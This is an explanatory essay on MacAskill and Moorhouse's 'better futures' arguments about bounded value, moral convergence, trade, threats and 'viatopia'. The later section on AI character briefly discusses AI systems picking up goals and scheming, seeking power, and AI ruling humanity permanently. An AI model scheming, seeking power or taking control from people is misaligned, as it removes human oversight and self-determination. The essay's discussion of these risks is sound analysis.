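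Nothing outside the theory determines how coarse the map should be. MacAskill says that by default the map's features are "just" mathematical structures "that generate the axiology we want" (an axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better). Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that a map fitted to a theorist's intuitions will give the results the theorist wants. If the map can be adjusted like this, a low score for the common-sense utopia is weak evidence that the utopia misses much. *Optimization and its Discontents* also argues that variety matters because people discover what is worth caring about by living in different ways, and that treating variety as an end in itself gets this backwards.

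The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that moving from the copies to the varied world makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill replied that the claim is about the pattern of value in the world, and that Thornley's principle would also rule out any value in art or nature beyond its effects on welfare. He also compared the choice to one within a single life, where most people would prefer a long life of varied joys to endless repetition of their best moment. A commenter on *The Saturation View* doubted this analogy because people judge their own lives as wholes and don't simply try to accumulate as many good things as they can.

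*The reified referent*, a post on the EA Forum, develops Thornley's objection with an example of two people in sealed rooms who never learn of each other. In one world, one person has a massage and the other has a wonderful meal. In a second world, both have the meal. All of these experiences are equally good. The Saturation View favours the first world, although it is better for neither person. One reply is that nobody experiences the sum of everyone's welfare either. The post admits that this reply is puzzling, but maintains that a sum at least counts only what people feel. This is a reasonable ground for preferring the total view, but the common-sense utopia still scores only about 10⁻²² on that view.

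Other critics doubt that the theory avoids the "repugnant conclusion", the claim that enough lives barely worth living would be better than any utopia. MacAskill blocks it by assuming that barely good experiences can light only a small part of the landscape. But a commenter on the forum summary of *The Saturation View* imagined lives that are barely worth living because their wonderful and terrible experiences almost cancel out, and these lives could all be different. The draft accepts this version of the conclusion if experiences are the unit of value, and MacAskill doesn't find it repugnant.

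He thinks very bad worlds provide the strongest argument against the view. If suffering saturates as happiness does, then once there is enough of one kind of suffering, adding vastly more does almost no further harm. If suffering doesn't saturate, tiny risks of enormous suffering dominate every decision, and much of the original motivation for a ceiling disappears.

### Uncertainty between theories

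Someone who isn't sure which theory is right needs a way to combine them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give three utilitarian views a one-third chance each of being correct. The view that caps only goods subtracts bads from goods. The scores are invented for illustration, and the utopia's real score on a linear view would be far lower than 0.0001.

| View | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
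|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Goods and bads bounded | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Only goods bounded | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The average score for the common-sense utopia is 0.533, so it counts as mostly great. But this average is valid only if the step from extinction to the best feasible future is equally important on all three views. Each view determines only the ratios within its own row, so multiplying a whole row by ten would describe the same view.

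Another approach is to find futures on whose value two views plausibly agree. The linear view and the view with a ceiling only on goods both count bads without limit, so perhaps they agree about how bad the worst future is. If so, matching their values for that future requires multiplying the linear row by 10,000. The two bounded views agree about all futures better than extinction, so their rows don't change.

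Moorhouse and MacAskill test these scales on a choice between two options. The safety-focused option gives a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Treating eutopia and dystopia as the best and worst feasible futures gives these expected values:

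| | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linear | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Goods and bads bounded | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Only goods bounded | 0.77 | −999.3 |
| Average, original scale | 0.53 | −332.7 |
| Average, linear row × 10,000 | 167.5 | 1,667.1 |

The upside-focused option is far worse than extinction on the original scale, but about ten times as good as the safety-focused option on the adjusted scale. Under a statistical method that adjusts the rows so that outcomes vary equally on each view, the two options score similarly, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

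The choice of scale changes the common-sense utopia's own score just as drastically. Multiplying the linear row by 10,000 lowers the utopia's value from 0.533 to about 0.00026 of the best feasible future's, even though confidence in each theory stays the same.

MacAskill called the original scale "a big mistake" in his comments on the summary, because only the notation makes it seem natural. The essay objects that the scale depends on the size of the reachable universe. When astronomers learned in the 1920s that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, anyone using this scale would have had to cut the influence of linear views on familiar choices by a similar factor. It would be absurd to ignore linear views just because more turned out to be at stake according to them.

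That is a good reason to reject the scale on which the common-sense utopia does best, but on the adjusted scale, someone 99% confident in the two bounded views and 1% confident in the linear one would still have to give the utopia a score of about 0.008. This is awkward because people adopt bounded views partly to stop small chances of vast value from dominating everything else, and here a small chance that the linear view is true dominates the score.

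Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that linear views should have more influence on choices among futures better than extinction, which would make even a fair compromise between theories fussy. As a counterargument, they note that a supporter of a linear view, before knowing what the world was like, might want most of their influence in worlds where far more value was achievable than in ours, leaving them little influence here. They call comparisons between theories "very thorny" and draw no strong conclusions. For anyone who gives bounded views substantial credence, the claim that the common-sense utopia falls far short of the best futures is no more secure than these comparisons.

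## What the argument implies for values after AGI

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, argues that even if mostly-great futures are a very small part of the likely ones, it doesn't follow that humanity will almost certainly miss them. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them. Wings also evolved in animals more than once, although only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for them.

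The argument raises the question of what might lead people to a great future, especially after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Most people might come to see what is good and pursue it. A minority might do so and trade with everyone else. Or a great future might come about without anyone aiming at it.

### If most people aim at the good

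The essay's name for the most hopeful possibility is "WAM-convergence", for widespread, accurate and motivational. Most people with power would arrive at the correct moral view and want to act on it. They would have to want whatever is best, and change course if they learned that it was something else. Someone devoted only to fighting poverty doesn't qualify. If such convergence were reliable, even a world dictator would probably work out what was valuable and bring it about. A surprising number of the essay's early readers believed this. (The word "correct" needn't imply objective moral facts. MacAskill says that people who don't believe in them can read it as "what I would prefer after ideal reflection".)

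People already agree about a lot, but mostly about things like health and wealth, which are useful for nearly any purpose. They have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two people walking in different directions from the same spot get farther apart the longer they walk.

Past moral progress is weak evidence too. Our values come from the history we are judging, so we would expect to approve of where it led. And much of that progress happened because mistreated groups protested and organised. Chickens and people who never exist can't do that, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain.

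Abundance might lead people to spend a larger share of their wealth on doing good. Most people want only so much for themselves, so once they are millions of times richer, they could spend nearly all their money on doing good even if they only weakly want to. But selfish wants may have no limit, since someone could want ever more years of bliss, or galaxies as collector's items. Billionaires today own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

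Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument against convergence is a dilemma about whether morality is objective. If there are objective moral facts, the truth would probably strike most people as strange or even alien. People might learn it and not care or, if moral beliefs do motivate them, prefer not to learn it, much as they avoid lectures on how much they ought to give to charity. If there are no objective facts, nothing leads different people to the same conclusions. Even two people who wanted the greatest total happiness would still have to agree on which experiences are happiest and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

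That last example depends on the case for fat tails. Two people who favour slightly different kinds of bliss lose most of what they want in each other's futures only if the best kind is far better than similar kinds, and there is little evidence for that. Still, the essay seems right that WAM-convergence is unlikely, because people would have to agree on much more than bliss. They could also miss their chance, because competition might shape the future without anyone choosing it, or an early decision might close off the best options before anyone had identified them.

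### If only some people do

The essay presents trade as more promising. If people with perhaps as little as a millionth of all power come to hold the right view and spend most of their resources on it, they might still get most of what they want. Similarly, a rich collector of Roman coins that show Julius Caesar can buy most of them while owning a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most other owners would rather have his money.

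Suppose most people regard the common-sense utopia as nearly ideal, while a small group holds the total view. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the small group could fill every other reachable galaxy with whatever it thinks best. The majority would get almost everything it wants, and the small group would give up only one galaxy in about 20 billion. The common-sense utopia scores very low on linear views, but this would do almost no harm because it would use so little of the available resources.

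Very capable AI could make such deals easier by finding them and by making contracts unbreakable. Some groups could even use the same resources for different goals. For example, if one group wants bliss and another wants wisdom, they might create beings that have both.

Trade achieves much less between groups that each want as much as possible of everything. Two religions that each want to fill the universe with worship of their own god have little to offer each other. Either would gain more from a deal with environmentalists. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in N has altruistic preferences when the bargaining happens, altruists will make up about 10/N of the people whose wants grow in proportion to resources. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, altruists would be about 1% of that group, and trade might not add much to that.

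The distribution of power matters as well. If only a few people have power, probably none of them holds the correct view. A majority could also ban things it doesn't care about but a minority values greatly.

Threats could ruin all this. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved. The people with the best values may also be the least willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked into the problem in depth, and that other researchers publish little on it because discussing threats might encourage people to make them.

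The prospects of reaching a mostly-great future through trade therefore depend both on threats and on which view of value is correct:

| Correct view | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, bads netted against goods | Likely, unless bads weigh heavily | Likely |
| Ceiling, goods and bads scored separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Linear | Unlikely, unless groups can share resources | Unlikely, unless groups can share resources |

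The essay may be too optimistic about separate scoring in cases where nobody carries out threats. Under separate scoring, one bad star system among 10²² good ones can remove half the achievable value, so a settlement between many groups, some of them indifferent to suffering, would have to prevent such systems almost everywhere.

### If nobody does

Humanity became vastly richer even though hardly anyone was trying to enrich the whole world. A great future might come about in a similar way if what is best for each person is also best overall. This would require that total wellbeing is all that matters, and that good experiences make people recognise that they are good. People pursuing their own interests would then all discover the same best experiences. Moorhouse and MacAskill think these two assumptions have some merit but aren't confident in either. Even if both are true, the best experiences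 may be so alien that nobody alive could have them and remain the same person. Self-interest also gives people little reason to create additional happy lives.

The essay concludes that a mostly-great future is unlikely to arise as a by-product of other aims. Any ambitious civilisation will acquire useful goods such as knowledge, which might also be valuable in themselves. But it would probably acquire far more of them if it wanted them for their own sake, just as a person who wants books for their own sake will end up with far more of them than a person who only wants to be well read.

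These arguments raised MacAskill's estimate of the expected value of a surviving future. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put it at less than 1% of what it could be. He later moved to about 10%, and then settled on 5–10%.

### The temptation to seek power

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two worlds in response to the idea that you should get as much power as you can if other people won't come to share your values. In one, minds with different starting points never converge. Suppose you hold a billionth of all power there, and the future is on track for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you controlled everything. Multiplying your power by a hundred would gain you only about a millionth of that full value.

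In the other world, many humans, AIs and aliens would converge under good conditions, and the future is already worth 10% of the best. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 is then enough to gain one part in a million. MacAskill thinks a person who devotes their life to the problem can do better than that, so he recommends acting as if we live in this world. He gives no evidence for the figure, and the comparison assumes the same unit of value in both worlds.

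Many people hold an intermediate view, that humans would converge with each other but not with AIs or aliens. According to the essay, this is less plausible because shared human preferences seem too vague to lead everyone to one narrow target. If people do converge, the cause is more likely to be something that would also influence other minds, such as much better arguments for the correct view.

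MacAskill adds that he cares less about the world without convergence, because his considered preferences there would probably be closer to common sense. In that world, the common-sense utopia might be much better by his own standards than it is on a linear view.

### Comparing survival with flourishing

MacAskill uses his estimate to set priorities. If S is the chance that humanity survives this century, and F is the average value of the futures in which it survives, as a fraction of the best future's value, then the expected value of the future is S × F. Removing all risk to survival would add (1 − S) × F, and making every surviving future as good as the best would add S × (1 − F). With S at 80% and F at 10%, these gains are 2 and 72 percentage points, as in the first essay, so the second is 36 times as large.

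The ratio depends heavily on F. With the same chance of survival, it is 396 if F is 1%, 76 if F is 5%, and 4 if F is 50%. If F is 80%, equal to the chance of survival, the two gains are equal. So an easygoing liberal who thinks most surviving futures will be nearly ideal has good reason to put survival first.

Nobody can make every surviving future perfect, though, so comparing complete solutions is little help in deciding what to do next. It is more useful to know that raising F from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all the risk to survival. That increase may not be achievable. MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his approach, and because of it he says only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority. It is also easier to tell whether a catastrophe has been prevented than whether the distant future has improved by 2.5 percentage points.

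The arithmetic also treats S and F as independent. A world that only just avoids extinction is probably badly coordinated, so its future may be worth less than average, which strengthens MacAskill's case. Very bad futures complicate the case, because if there were enough of them to make F negative, a higher chance of survival would count as a loss in the formula.

### A waystation, and AI that helps people reflect

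None of this requires a plan for the ideal society. MacAskill says we should assume we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) instead proposes an intermediate stage, called a viatopia, from which society is well placed to reach a near-best future even if nobody yet knows what it would look like. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what to do with their life can still see that a good education will keep their options open.

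MacAskill borrows the idea of "primary goods" from the philosopher John Rawls, who used the term for things that people want whatever their other goals. A society's primary goods might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and let better arguments win over time.

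The common-sense utopia already has much of this. It is rich and peaceful, it has many cultures, and its science advances without putting the world at risk. It scores low as a final state, but it could be an excellent waystation if its people also kept asking what was best and remained free to change course.

A viatopia also depends on the character of AI systems. MacAskill wants them to have good, reflective values and not merely to be corrigible (accepting of human correction). In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he described a range from AI as obedient as a hammer to AI that acts entirely on its own goals. He prefers something in between. Such an AI would help a person with an ethical dilemma think about their values, but it wouldn't tell them that a particular moral theory is true.

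The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that pure obedience might be safer, because an AI with no goals has no reason to seek power. MacAskill called this "a great argument" but wasn't sure whether it works. He added that if developers gave an AI no goals, any sign of scheming would be a clear warning. But AI systems learn from text written by people with goals, so an AI given none might pick one up at random. A system trained to obey every order might also take on the character of a person who would do so. He thinks only experiments can settle the matter.

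Another difficulty is political. MacAskill points out that a handful of people at AI companies decide what these systems are like. If billions of people rely on the same few systems to guide their moral reflection, they may come to agree because of that shared influence, and their agreement would not be evidence that they are right.

### Human values and successor values

Reflection might lead people away from values that we would recognise as human. People with "humanity forever" views would resist this, while others would welcome it. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse gives Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor" to humanity as an example of the second view, and suggests that the two sides might trade. People who mainly want their own part of the universe to stay human might get that without everyone else giving up much.

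That depends on humans having enough power to bargain. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects that even optimistic visions of the future after AGI leave little room for human self-determination. She describes someone at a large AI lab who expects AI to rule humanity permanently and prefers this to everyone dying. Humans might be happy and safe in such a future, but they couldn't insist on any agreement about the galaxies. People in the common-sense utopia are free to live as they like, but its description leaves open whether they govern themselves.

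### Objections to steering by the best

The reader who imagined society as a drifting ship also raised a practical objection in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves think humanity will probably miss the best futures even if it aims at them, so the reader asked why we shouldn't make reliable improvements from where we are and settle for a very good future that is easier to reach. The reader cited the political philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* that pursuing a distant ideal can mean giving up nearby improvements, which we understand much better.

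Forethought's earlier essay on viatopia answered a similar view, which Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering". Solving the most urgent problems one at a time has many advantages, but the transition to superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once. Someone has to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for wiser decisions. The two approaches mostly agree, since building a viatopia largely means improving the ship. They conflict only when a safe improvement now would permanently rule out something much better. In that case, Gaus's point about our ignorance is a reason to keep the option open, but also a reason to doubt that we can tell which option is better.

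A reader of Forethought's newsletter had a more basic doubt, that hoping for a consensus is itself utopian. The reader argued that if "we" could have a productive discussion about where to go, we would already have had it. Trade is a partial answer, because people can make deals without agreeing about what is good. They would still have to agree on rules for bargaining and on how to stop threats.

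Someone working on AI safety might say that these questions can wait. If AI does what its developers intend and decent people control it, they will have plenty of time to think about ethics, with better help than we have now. This argument is persuasive for questions like population ethics, but less so for who controls AI and what character it has, because companies are settling those matters now and early decisions may be hard to reverse. People in the discussion thread also considered whether to pause AI development immediately, to leave time for work on these questions. One reply tentatively guessed that a pause would do perhaps ten times as much good later, once AI could help.

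The most serious charge is that hopes for a perfect future are dangerous. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Neither Moorhouse nor MacAskill appears to have replied to the article. Their distinction between valuing a gamble and choosing it gives people who think it wrong to impose such risks on others a reason to refuse, but it doesn't restrain someone who believes the right act is always the one with the best expected outcome. For that person, S × F implies that halving humanity's chance of survival would be acceptable if it more than doubled the value of surviving futures. MacAskill's practical advice weighs against such a gamble, because a viatopia has a very low risk of catastrophe and extinction ends every option humans have. But that advice rests on caution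 about our own moral judgement, which the people Hendrycks is worried about may not share.

Other writers want positive visions without that kind of zeal. Stephen Cave, who directs a centre on the future of intelligence at Cambridge, argues in *Principles for a New Utopianism* (Cave, 2026) for a pragmatic utopianism of "humility and hope". He published the essay with the DeepMind Institute, a platform started by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind. His case is separate from MacAskill's and draws on the turmoil of the twentieth century, but both think that averting apocalypse isn't enough and that people should be humble about their ideals. Cave wants AGI to help establish the conditions for human flourishing, whereas MacAskill's viatopia leaves open whether the best futures will be human.
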